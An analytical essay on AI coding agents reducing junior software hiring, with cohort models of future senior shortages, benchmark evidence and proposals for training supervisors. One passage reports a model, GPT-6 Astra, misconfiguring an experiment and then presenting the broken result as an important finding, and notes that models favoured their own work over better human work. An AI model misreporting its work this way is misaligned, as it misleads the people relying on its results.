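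Now suppose the engineer would stay for four years after training and then spend six at a rival, and each employer would make $50,000 a year from them. The firm that pays for the training would get back only $200,000 of the $280,000 it spent, so it doesn't train anyone. Yet the rival would have gained $300,000, and the engineer would have earned more too. All three could have been better off if the rival had shared the cost, but when the training starts nobody knows who the rival will be.

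Acemoglu and Pischke identify this benefit to future employers as a market failure that better loans wouldn't fix. Contrary to the usual account, poaching reduces training only if the new employer gets some of the benefit. In Becker's competitive market it gets none, because it pays engineers the full value of what they produce. The market failure therefore depends on the same gap between output and pay that leads firms to train people at all.

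Another failure can arise because each firm is too small to affect how much people in its industry learn. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe an industry in which workers learn by doing tasks, so every task a firm automates leaves them a little less to learn from. Firms don't take this loss into account, since their workers may use their skills elsewhere. A single worker can't prevent the automation by taking a pay cut either, because the firm decides what to automate for many workers at once.

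In some versions of the paper's model, the same technology can lead to two lasting outcomes. In one, firms automate little and skilled managers keep creating new work for juniors. In the other, automation removes most of the work that people learn from, and cheaper technology makes this worse. The paper's term for the extreme case is a "human-capital trap". Profits are about the same in both outcomes and the losses fall mostly on workers, so firms would have little reason to leave the trap even if they recognized it. The model doesn't estimate which outcome the software industry is heading for.

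Asriyan and colleagues show that automation can lower long-run output even in an economy with perfect competition and perfect credit markets, so a bad long-run result doesn't prove that the market has failed. No policy could prevent this drop in output without hurting somebody, because people who are already senior when automation arrives get higher pay without having had lower pay as juniors. Later generations bear the loss. One could reasonably want to protect them, but the argument would rest on fairness between generations rather than on inefficiency.

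Firms would cut junior jobs if they needed fewer engineers, but also if they needed engineers and hoped someone else would train them, so hiring figures can't distinguish the two cases. Firms that expect a shortage of senior engineers and still don't train any would be better evidence of a market failure. The South Korean founder who let many of his juniors go fits that description, since he considered the supply of future seniors a serious problem. The executive who hires nobody below mid-level may fit it too. These are only two employers, but they show that a firm can expect a shortage and leave the training to others. Warning such employers about the shortage wouldn't help, since they already expect it, but subsidies or training levies, which firms pay into a shared fund, could make them more willing to train juniors.

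## Whether and when a shortage of supervisors would appear

A firm that trains nobody can go years without running short of senior engineers, because most of the seniors it will need in 2031 are already working. Whether the industry runs short after that depends on how fast the number of seniors falls and how much supervision AI coding still needs.

### From fewer juniors to fewer seniors

In this illustrative model, an industry hires 100 juniors every year. Each year, 5% of the people in every group leave the profession. The others become senior six years after starting and retire after 31 years. After *t* years, the number left from one year's hires is

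100 × 0.95^t

About 74 of the 100 reach senior level, and about 21 are still there in the last year before retirement. The industry has about 1,062 seniors, who come from 25 of these yearly groups.

Suppose the industry now cuts junior hiring and never restores it. The number of seniors stays the same until the sixth year, when the first smaller group reaches senior level. Once *k* smaller groups have arrived, the shortfall in seniors is

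cut × (1 − 0.95^k) / (1 − 0.95^25)

| Years since the cut | Smaller groups at senior level | Fewer seniors after a 20% cut | Fewer seniors after a 65% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| 15 | 10 | 11.1% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 25 | 20% | 65% |

A cut in junior hiring takes 30 years to become an equal percentage cut in seniors. The often-repeated figure of a 67% fall in junior postings may be unreliable, but if junior hiring had dropped by that much in 2023 and stayed there, the shortfall of seniors in 2031 would be about 13%.

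The actual cut in American junior hiring is probably between 20% and 65%. Young developers' employment fell by 20%, and new-graduate hiring at the twelve large companies in SignalFire's data fell by 65%. If the cut began in 2023 and lasts, the model gives a 6% to 20% shortfall of supervisors in 2033.

This model is based on an industry that isn't growing. If junior hiring had been rising by 3% a year, and kept rising at that rate from a lower level after the cut, recent hires would make up a larger share of the seniors. After ten years, the two cuts would then leave about 8% and 25% fewer seniors than there would have been without them. With the smaller cut, the number of seniors would still grow by about 7% over the last five of those years.

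Farrag (2026) warns in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* that juniors who get hired may also learn less because of AI. Farrag expects the damage to become visible only between 2030 and 2035, when the juniors of 2025 should be taking on senior work. If hiring fell by 20% and a quarter of those who would have become seniors never got good enough, the effect would be the same as a 40% cut in hiring, and the ten-year shortfall would double to about 12.5%.

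Later retirement could close some of the gap without any extra hiring. If every senior retired four years later, the industry would have about 7% more seniors, enough to offset the 20% cut but only a third of the loss from the 65% cut. Keeping seniors matters about as much as hiring juniors. If an extra 1% of seniors left each year, perhaps because they disliked reviewing agents' work, the industry would lose about 7% of its seniors over ten years, slightly more than from the 20% cut.

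### Fewer computer science students

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell more than 12% in autumn 2026 and 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Graduate enrolment fell 27% over the same two years.

Total enrolment changes more slowly than the number of new students, much as junior employment changes more slowly than hiring. If a four-year programme has two classes of the old size and two smaller ones, an 18% fall in total enrolment means the smaller classes are 36% below the old size. The drop in new students is probably less than that, since some existing students will have switched to other subjects.

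A student who started in 2026 would graduate in 2030 and become a senior engineer around 2036. For now, the fall in enrolment hardly affects the supply of engineers, because there are too few junior jobs even for today's graduates. It could slow a recovery if firms want more juniors around 2030 and there are fewer graduates to hire.

Students also turned away from computing after the dot-com crash that began in 2000, when internet companies' share prices collapsed and many programmers lost their jobs. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. It didn't return to its 2004 level until about 2015, and then rose far above it.

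This suggests that students come back when the jobs do, but slowly. A drop in degrees needn't mean an equal drop in engineers, since most people in computer occupations studied something else. But the dot-com crash is a poor guide to whether the junior jobs will return. When demand recovered then, firms still needed people to fix simple bugs and write tests, but they can now give much of that work to AI agents.

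### How fast agents are improving

METR measures an AI system by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

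A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so a person or a tool has to identify the failures. METR can do this because it can check the answers to its tasks. The online shop also had tests, but they didn't cover orders that change after payment.

The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such errors are quite possible for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,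 2026) reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth therefore represented less progress than it seemed to, but this doesn't imply that progress on long tasks will slow down.

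Forecasts based on these horizons have a mixed record. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November results show no slowdown yet. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the guess much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

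Time horizons are also a poor measure of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test is much closer to supervision than writing code that passes a test. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure a trend.

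AI's judgement may keep improving more slowly than its coding because judgement is harder to train. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. It is harder to check whether a software design will still suit a business in three years.

### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate.

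Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. A firm could plausibly need very few people to watch over routine operations but many to supervise work on difficult software.

These figures measure how often agents need help during a task, and somebody may still have to check the result afterwards. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

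In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour time horizon as 27 hours of dependable work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some tasks people assign at work may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even 80% reliability would be far too low for the shop's payment code. To decide whether it could stop checking, the shop would need to know what agents get right 99.9% of the time, and none of these studies measures that.

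Epoch AI tested models on its own work, from coding and data analysis to designing graphics and planning research, and judged them by the standards it sets for its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in October the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. They count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup.

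Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's staff standard on any task in November. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to leave reviewing to AI.

This result is less reassuring for human supervisors than it seems. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing such tasks leaves only those AI hasn't mastered, so the test will keep showing shortfalls. The best average score also rose from 65% to 82% in the three weeks between the two reports. Epoch is a single employer that mostly does research, so its results are only a rough guide to how AI would perform on payment systems or hospital software.

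### Training time and AI forecasts

A junior who starts work in January 2027 would become a senior engineer in 2033. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

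Such an AI could probably do most of a senior software engineer's work. If it arrived when forecast, the junior would still be in their first year, and even if it arrived five years later, the junior wouldn't yet be senior. Firms might still want people to take responsibility for the software, but they would need far fewer engineers to read the code.

METR's trend leads to a similar conclusion. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. If each doubling takes twice as long, they will reach it in mid-2030. But extending the current trend to late 2032 gives a horizon of about 14,000 working years, which shows that a few years of data are a poor basis for predicting the next six.

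The fastest forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, and there is some evidence that this is already happening. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The finding didn't come from a controlled experiment, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not mean faster progress in judgement.

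OpenAI's plans are only slightly slower. Its earlier *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI wants humans to supervise this system, and says its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

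The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. Before the November update, even the author who expected this kind of AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this much in one update could change back, so they are a weak basis for deciding to stop training people. They are still a serious reason to doubt that a career supervising agents will last 25 years.

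### Three possible levels of demand

The number of senior engineers the industry needs depends on how much software it builds and how much of their time each piece takes. In this invented example, 100 stands for the number needed today.

| | Software built | Senior time per piece | Seniors needed in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few supervisors | 5 times as much | 1/20 of today's | 25 |
| Steady need | 4 times as much | 1/4 of today's | 100 |
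| Software boom | 5 times as much | 1/3 of today's | 167 |

In the cohort model, an industry with 100 seniors today would have about 94 in 2033 after a 20% cut in junior hiring, or about 80 after a 65% cut.

If **supervision soon needs few people**, even the 80 seniors left after the larger cut would compete for 25 jobs. Training juniors to join them would waste the firm's money and the juniors' time. Hiring a junior could still make sense if their current work repays the cost within a year or so, as Majors thought it usually did before agents. But the firm shouldn't promise them a future as a supervisor.

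If **the need stays about the same**, the industry would be 6 to 20 seniors short in 2033, and the gap would keep growing. This is the situation the pipeline argument describes. Juniors who start today would become senior as experienced engineers became scarce and expensive, so a firm that could keep those juniors would benefit. Later retirement could cover a gap of 6 for a few years, but not a gap of 20.

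If **cheaper software leads to a boom**, the industry would be short of seniors even if it had never cut junior hiring. After the 20% cut, it would be short 73 seniors, 67 because of growth and six because of the cut. The shortage could begin well before 2033, because demand can rise faster than the industry can train engineers. This scenario is the strongest case for hiring juniors now, but returning to the old rate of hiring wouldn't be nearly enough.

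The results on judgement tasks suggest that firms will still need skilled supervisors for the next year or two. Recent growth in adverts for senior engineers also fits steady or booming demand better than a collapse in demand. But a junior who starts today won't be senior until 2033, and nobody has good evidence about how much supervision agents will need by then.

### Training as insurance

This uncertainty is a reason to train engineers. Training people who turn out not to be needed would waste some money, but if the industry trains nobody and progress stalls, or agents prove unreliable in ways that appear only after years of use, it will take about six years to produce the engineers it needs. Someone who thinks slow progress is unlikely could still support training as a precaution, especially for software that runs banks or hospitals.

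But this insurance costs money. In the earlier break-even example, two years of training cost the firm $280,000 after subtracting the value of the trainee's work, and trained engineers then stayed for an average of five years. The firm's gain or loss depends on how much a trained engineer's value to it exceeds their pay.

| Demand for supervisors | Yearly value to the firm | Gain or loss per trainee |
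|---|---|---|
| Few needed | $0 | −$280,000 |
| About as valuable as now | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Much more valuable | $125,000 | +$345,000 |

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the firm gains about $12,000 per trainee on average. If there is a 50% chance that firms will need few supervisors and a 25% chance of each of the other two outcomes, the firm loses about $61,000 per trainee on average.

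The firm can limit its losses by stopping early. If it can tell after one year that it will need few supervisors and lets the trainee go, it loses $140,000 instead of $280,000. With the same 50% chance of needing few supervisors, it now comes out about $9,000 ahead on average.

But stopping the training early shifts some of the risk to the trainee, who is then out of work and half trained for a job that hardly exists any more. The firm is also partly protected, because if agents no longer need much supervision, it loses money on its trainees but saves far more on the rest of its engineering payroll. The trainee has only one career, so they can't spread the risk.

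Uncertainty about AI weakens the case for asking juniors to accept lower pay in exchange for training, since the skill they learn could lose its value before it earns them higher pay. Graduates who aren't hired face the same uncertainty, without a salary or training.

The risk of poaching also gives each firm a reason to buy less of this insurance than the industry as a whole needs.

The industry could partly protect itself against a shortage. In the cohort model, cutting junior hiring by about 32% instead of 65% would reduce the ten-year shortfall from 20% to 10%. Paying seniors to postpone retirement would be quicker to start and easier to stop if agents improved. However, it would delay the shortage by only a few years, and seniors who let agents do most of the work might lose some of the skill they were staying on to provide.

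## Ways to train engineers to supervise AI

Once agents do the routine work that juniors used to learn from, a firm that wants to train juniors has to decide what to teach them and set aside time for it. In a position paper, Kohl and Carro argue that software engineering should centre on stating what a program is for, keeping control of its architecture and verifying the result. They do not test how to reach these aims.

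IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources, and 71% named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as their workforce's most essential skill. Only 29% of 8,800 employees ranked judgement as important. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, so it is weak evidence about software jobs in particular.

### The preceptor proposal

Russinovich and Hanselman want firms to assign junior engineers to preceptors, who would be specially trained senior engineers. They take the idea from nursing, where an experienced nurse teaches a new one on the ward. Each preceptor would have three to five juniors for at least a year, on a team that builds a real product.

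The preceptor and the junior use coding agents together. The junior helps write the instructions, trace faults and review the code, while the preceptor watches what the junior accepts and rejects. At the online shop, a preceptor who noticed that each retry used a new payment key would ask the junior what happens if the first charge went through, instead of fixing the problem. The preceptor's job is to explain the reasoning that senior engineers usually leave unspoken.

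Russinovich and Hanselman also suggest a beginner's mode for coding agents. The agent would ask juniors questions before writing any code, quiz them on the main decisions and track their weak points. Preceptors could read the chat logs and might see confusion that juniors now reveal only to AI. But juniors who know a senior colleague will read the logs may ask their embarrassing questions elsewhere.

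The proposal doesn't specify how many hours a preceptor would spend with each junior. Suppose it is four hours a week for 48 weeks, and a senior engineer costs $120 an hour. Each junior then takes up

4 × 48 × $120 = $23,040

of senior time in a year, and a preceptor with four juniors spends 40% of the week on them. The real cost could be much higher, because agents make a senior engineer's time more valuable. If an hour of it is now worth three times as much to the firm, each junior uses up about $69,000 worth.

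Shopify's *Zero Experience, Infinite Leverage* describes a way of sharing what senior engineers know that takes almost no extra time from them. The company, which makes software for online shops, considers their time the bottleneck in its internships. Its staff work with an agent called River in open chat channels, where interns can read how the chief executive or the head of engineering talks a problem through. But watching an expert wasn't enough for most of the trainee surgeons in Beane's study, so reading a channel probably helps most when the intern has already tried a similar problem.

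Russinovich has said Microsoft is piloting such programmes, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026). Russinovich and Hanselman's original article contains no results or definition of success. They want firms to measure mentoring and pay for it, and Hanselman calls measuring senior engineers' effect on people as well as products "our goal". However, a firm could easily end up counting mentoring sessions, which would measure the preceptors' effort but not what the juniors learned.

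Online commenters quoted by InfoQ doubt that preceptorship would survive in a real company. One thinks seniors may refuse to teach people who could replace them. But at every company Majors knew of that had started hiring juniors in recent years, senior engineers had lobbied for it. LeadDev points out that preceptorship slows development at first, so a firm has to value it as a way of keeping staff. If it does keep staff, it would also reduce the risk of poaching, but nobody will know whether it does until a firm publishes how long its trainees stay.

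### What juniors would practise

A preceptor needs something to do with a junior all year. Four practices come up often, and each trains a different part of supervision.

The simplest way is to make juniors explain an agent's code before they merge it, which trains them to understand code they didn't write. In a 2018 meta-analysis of research on learning in general, Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that prompting people to explain material to themselves raised their test scores by about half a standard deviation. Several of the Brazilian developers already hold themselves to a similar rule. However, a junior can ask the agent for an explanation and repeat it. A preceptor can get round this by asking the junior to predict what the code will do, such as what happens in the shop's code if the program restarts between two attempts, and then running it to check.

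Doing some work without AI trains people to form and test their own theories about a fault. Russinovich told an interviewer that students need some classes "where using AI is considered cheating". Of the four practices, this one has the most direct support from experiments on programmers, since Shen and Tamkin's participants learned more about a new library without AI. No experiment has shown how much of this practice a working engineer needs. If a junior fixes one bug a week without AI, and it takes six hours instead of one, the firm gives up five hours, or an eighth of the junior's working week. It makes sense to choose bugs that require an understanding of the system, and to let the junior look up syntax.

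Reviewers can also practise on code with planted faults. A senior engineer puts a mistake in a working change and asks a junior to review it, which trains the junior to notice faults in code that looks fine. Airports train security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A software firm can reuse its own old bugs, whose consequences it already knows. It must keep the faulty version in a separate copy so that nobody releases it by accident.

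The last practice is to involve juniors in incident response, the work of finding and fixing a fault while customers are affected. InfoQ lists it among the skills that juniors will need in the next two to three years. Juniors learn to use a running system's records to work out what it is doing, often with incomplete information. If 300 of the shop's customers complained that they had paid twice, a junior working beside a senior would find that each order had two charges with different keys, trace them to the retry code and help decide whether to switch it off.

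Serious incidents are too rare and too urgent to be engineers' only training, so some firms rehearse them. Google's published handbook on running large systems describes a role-play called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer presents the symptoms of an outage and another says what they would check. The exercise is well established, but the handbook's recommendation is based on experience rather than a controlled trial.

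These four practices mostly train people to check and correct software. Learning to decide what to build takes a different kind of assignment. Instead of asking a junior to "add a CSV export endpoint", Trindade suggests asking them to let customers export their billing history. An agent can write the code for either request, but the second also requires the junior to find out what belongs in the export and how fast it must run for a customer with ten years of purchases. Trindade once worked at a company that dropped its seniors-only policy and took on interns, and a few years later some of them were outperforming people it had hired as seniors. This is a single anecdote from before coding agents, and Trindade favours hiring juniors.

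### Testing whether a trainee can supervise

Firms could also plant faults to measure whether the training works. Suppose a firm takes 60 changes that agents made to its code and plants one fault in each of 12. Some of the faults are common mistakes, and others break rules that only people at the firm know, like the shop's rule about adding items after paying. A trainee, a senior engineer and an AI reviewer each review all 60 changes separately. A year later, the trainee reviews a second set of the same difficulty. In the invented results below, the AI reviewer misses four faults in each set.

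| Reviewer | Planted faults found | Found among the 4 that the AI missed | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, first month | 4 of 12 | 0 | 12 | 15 hours |
| Trainee, after a year | 8 of 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 hours |
| Senior engineer | 9 of 12 | 3 | 3 | 10 hours |
| AI reviewer | 8 of 12 | | 8 | 20 minutes |

False alarms have to count against the score, because someone who objected to every change would find all 12 faults. Someone also has to check each apparent false alarm by hand, since it may be a real fault that nobody had noticed.

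After a year, the trainee and the AI reviewer each find eight faults, though the trainee takes 12 hours, 36 times as long as the AI. The trainee still catches two faults that the AI misses, which brings their combined total to ten, compared with 11 for the AI and a senior. If the trainee had found the same eight faults as the AI, the firm would have paid for 12 hours of work and caught nothing extra. A firm that already uses AI reviewers should therefore train juniors on the faults those reviewers miss, and update that set of faults as the reviewers improve.

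Twelve faults are too few to judge one person, because someone who finds eight might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The test is better suited to comparing training methods. A firm with 40 new juniors could give 20 of them, chosen at random, preceptors and compare the two groups' scores at the end of the year. The firm should also check later whether high scorers let fewer faults through in their real work.

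The test would probably overstate how well everyone catches faults, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A fifth of the changes in this test contain a planted fault, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see from good agents. The firm could get a more realistic score by occasionally planting a fault in a junior's ordinary reviews and blocking that change from being merged.

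A reviewer who spots a fault must also be willing to object. In IBM's survey, 41% of human resources heads thought their employees might not feel safe challenging AI output. Where HR heads at least shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where HR heads only gave advice. This may be because better-run companies both give HR heads that responsibility and make employees feel safe to object. Still, a junior who catches faults well in a private test might approve the same faults at work when a deadline is close and the agent sounds certain.

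### Interviewing for supervision

A firm can shorten training by choosing people who already have some of the skill. Laurie Voss, who writes as Seldo, thinks junior hiring collapsed largely because firms can't tell who would be good at the new job. The usual coding interview asks candidates to write a short program, which an AI agent can now do better than they can. Voss's explanation may help explain why hiring hasn't recovered, but it can't explain the early part of the fall.

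Several companies have changed their interviews. In 2025, Canva, which makes design software, replaced its round on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI. Meta did the same with one of its two on-site coding rounds, and Google is piloting rounds that test whether candidates can understand existing code. One team at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews, though many people have wrongly reported this as a company-wide policy.

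Voss proposes giving each candidate two AI models. One plays a customer with a problem, and the candidate uses the other to build a solution. The interviewer sees whether the candidate works out what the customer needs, which may differ from what the customer asks for. At the online shop, the simulated customer might ask for failed payments to retry automatically. It might reveal only when asked that shoppers can add items to an order after paying, so a candidate who starts building straight away would miss this.

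Every candidate should face the same customer with the same hidden facts. Voss cites a 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues, which put the correlation between interview scores and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, where everyone gets the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these figures shows that structured interviews account for only about 18% of the differences in performance, and unstructured ones about 4%. An AI customer could make the interview less structured by revealing a hidden fact to one candidate but not the next.

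Voss's interview is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it predicts who will become a good engineer. It also tests the ability to decide what to build far more than the ability to check the result. A candidate could ask the customer excellent questions and still accept code that charges people twice. Planting a fault in what the second model builds would test both abilities.

Some firms use internships to assess potential hires. Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026) reports that at the Indian Institutes of Technology, whose graduates employers compete for, companies are hiring fewer people for conventional software jobs and recruiting more through internships and the job offers that follow them. Voss considers internships too slow and expensive for start-ups, which rarely have enough experienced staff to look after interns.

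### Firms that promised to hire juniors

IBM made the best-known promise to hire more beginners in February 2026, when its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Her reason was that a firm that stops hiring beginners may later have to poach mid-level staff at a 30% premium and then pay to get them up to speed, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026).

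Outsiders can't tell whether IBM is keeping its promise to triple entry-level US hiring. Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that the company declined to disclose hiring figures, so tripling could mean going from 200 people to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. IBM also counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, which makes the pledge broader than the tripling of graduate hiring that IMD described. According to People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss*, LaMoreaux stood by the plan in July after IBM's share price fell about 25%. That is some evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show how many people IBM has hired.

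LaMoreaux said that an entry-level developer used to spend 34 hours a week coding, and now works on marketing, visits clients or builds new products. Time with clients should help juniors learn what to build, but they may not learn to find a race condition if they spend too little of the week working with code.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, announced in September 2025 that it aimed to hire as many as 1,111 interns over 2026 (Russell, Knecht and Cheong, *Help build the future*). According to its *One year later* (2026), it had taken on more than 750 across 48 teams by October 2026, about two-thirds of the goal with under three months left. Cloudflare told Information Age that 30% to 50% of its past interns ended up in full-time jobs there. At that rate, 750 interns would lead to 225 to 375 full-time jobs. The rate may well be lower now that there are so many more interns,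 and in May Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would cut about 1,100 staff as it reorganised around AI agents.

Shopify has expanded its internships even faster. According to Shopifreaks' summary of a report by The Logic, Shopify had 25 engineering interns in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025, with another 1,000 planned for 2026. CoderPad's *In the AI Era, Shopify Is Investing in Junior Engineers* reports that Shopify's head of engineering described a tenfold increase, which implies a starting point nearer 100.

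But Shopify also stopped taking new students from a Californian university into a programme that combines a degree with work at the company. Fewer of that programme's interns were reportedly getting permanent jobs, and Shopify laid some off before they finished. Sources blamed weak academic standards at the university. One also told The Logic that, now that AI is so widely used, staff seemed unsure how to judge the interns' work, manage them or look after them. This complaint is anonymous and concerns one small programme, but a company could have the same problem if it takes on a thousand interns before it knows how to judge what they learn.

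Dropbox plans a smaller increase of 25% in its internship and graduate programmes, partly because younger workers are good with AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. An intern who stays for one summer learns very little of what a senior engineer knows, so these plans will increase the number of engineers who can supervise AI only if permanent jobs follow.

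Many graduates are finding work at smaller businesses that want help with AI. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes a graduate who sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. Colleges are responding with internships tailored to particular businesses and more training in AI tools. A job at a smaller business gives graduates real problems and users, but they may have no senior software engineer to explain their mistakes.

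### Subsidies, levies and repayment agreements

Governments can make training cheaper for firms that would otherwise leave it to their rivals. In the earlier break-even example, a firm lost $30,000 on each trainee, so a subsidy of that size would make it willing to train. The cost to taxpayers depends on how many trainees the firm would have hired anyway. If firms claim the subsidy for 100 juniors and would have hired 80 without it, the government pays

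100 × $30,000 / 20 = $150,000

for each additional one. Samuel Mühlemann and colleagues studied Swiss apprenticeships in 2007 and found that lower costs made firms more likely to start training, but had no effect on how many apprentices a firm took once it trained at all. A subsidy for software firms might therefore achieve more if it went only to those that had no juniors.

A tax credit works like a subsidy but is paid through a lower tax bill, so it doesn't help a start-up without profits. South Carolina introduced a credit of $1,000 a year per apprentice in 2007, and the number of registered apprenticeship programmes in the state grew from about 90 to more than 1,000 over the following decade or so. The state also sent staff to help firms set up their programmes for free, which may have mattered more than the money. A $1,000 credit would hardly affect a decision that loses a software firm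 $30,000.

A training levy takes money from all large employers and returns it to those that train, so a firm that only hires workers trained elsewhere still pays. Since 2017, Britain has charged employers 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million, and firms in England can spend the money on approved apprenticeships, including ones in software development. A software company with a £50 million pay bill owes about £235,000 a year. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England nevertheless fell by about a quarter in the levy's first full year. New rules on training content came in around the same time, so the levy may not have caused all of the fall.

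Employers also spent much of the money on older, existing staff, including managers taking master's-level courses. The government has since restricted funding for those courses mainly to people under 22. A levy meant to produce future supervisors of AI would need a similar restriction from the start. Because a junior's pay costs a software firm far more than any course, the levy would also have to cover wages, which the British one doesn't. In the United States, the closest proposal is Senator Moreno's tax on outsourcing, whose revenue would go towards training American workers in general.

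The American government is also trying to hire more beginners. In August 2026, its personnel office told federal agencies to recruit more early-career and technology staff (Michelle, 2026, *After Workforce Cuts, Trump Administration Launches New Push To Recruit Tech, Early-Career*). This followed large cuts to the federal workforce, so the new recruits may have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

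Firms can protect their spending on training without public money by making trainees sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early. Some companies that train programmers and place them with clients have used these contracts. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied them at a large American trucking firm and found that drivers who would owe money for leaving quit less often. They estimated that the contracts made training more profitable for the firm and left the drivers worse off.

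These agreements can also trap a junior in a job that teaches nothing, since the firm can charge them for leaving whether or not it trained them. California has banned most such contracts signed since January 2026, except those for state-approved apprenticeships. Where they remain legal, a fairer version would charge departing trainees only if they had passed an outside exam, perhaps one on finding faults planted in code.
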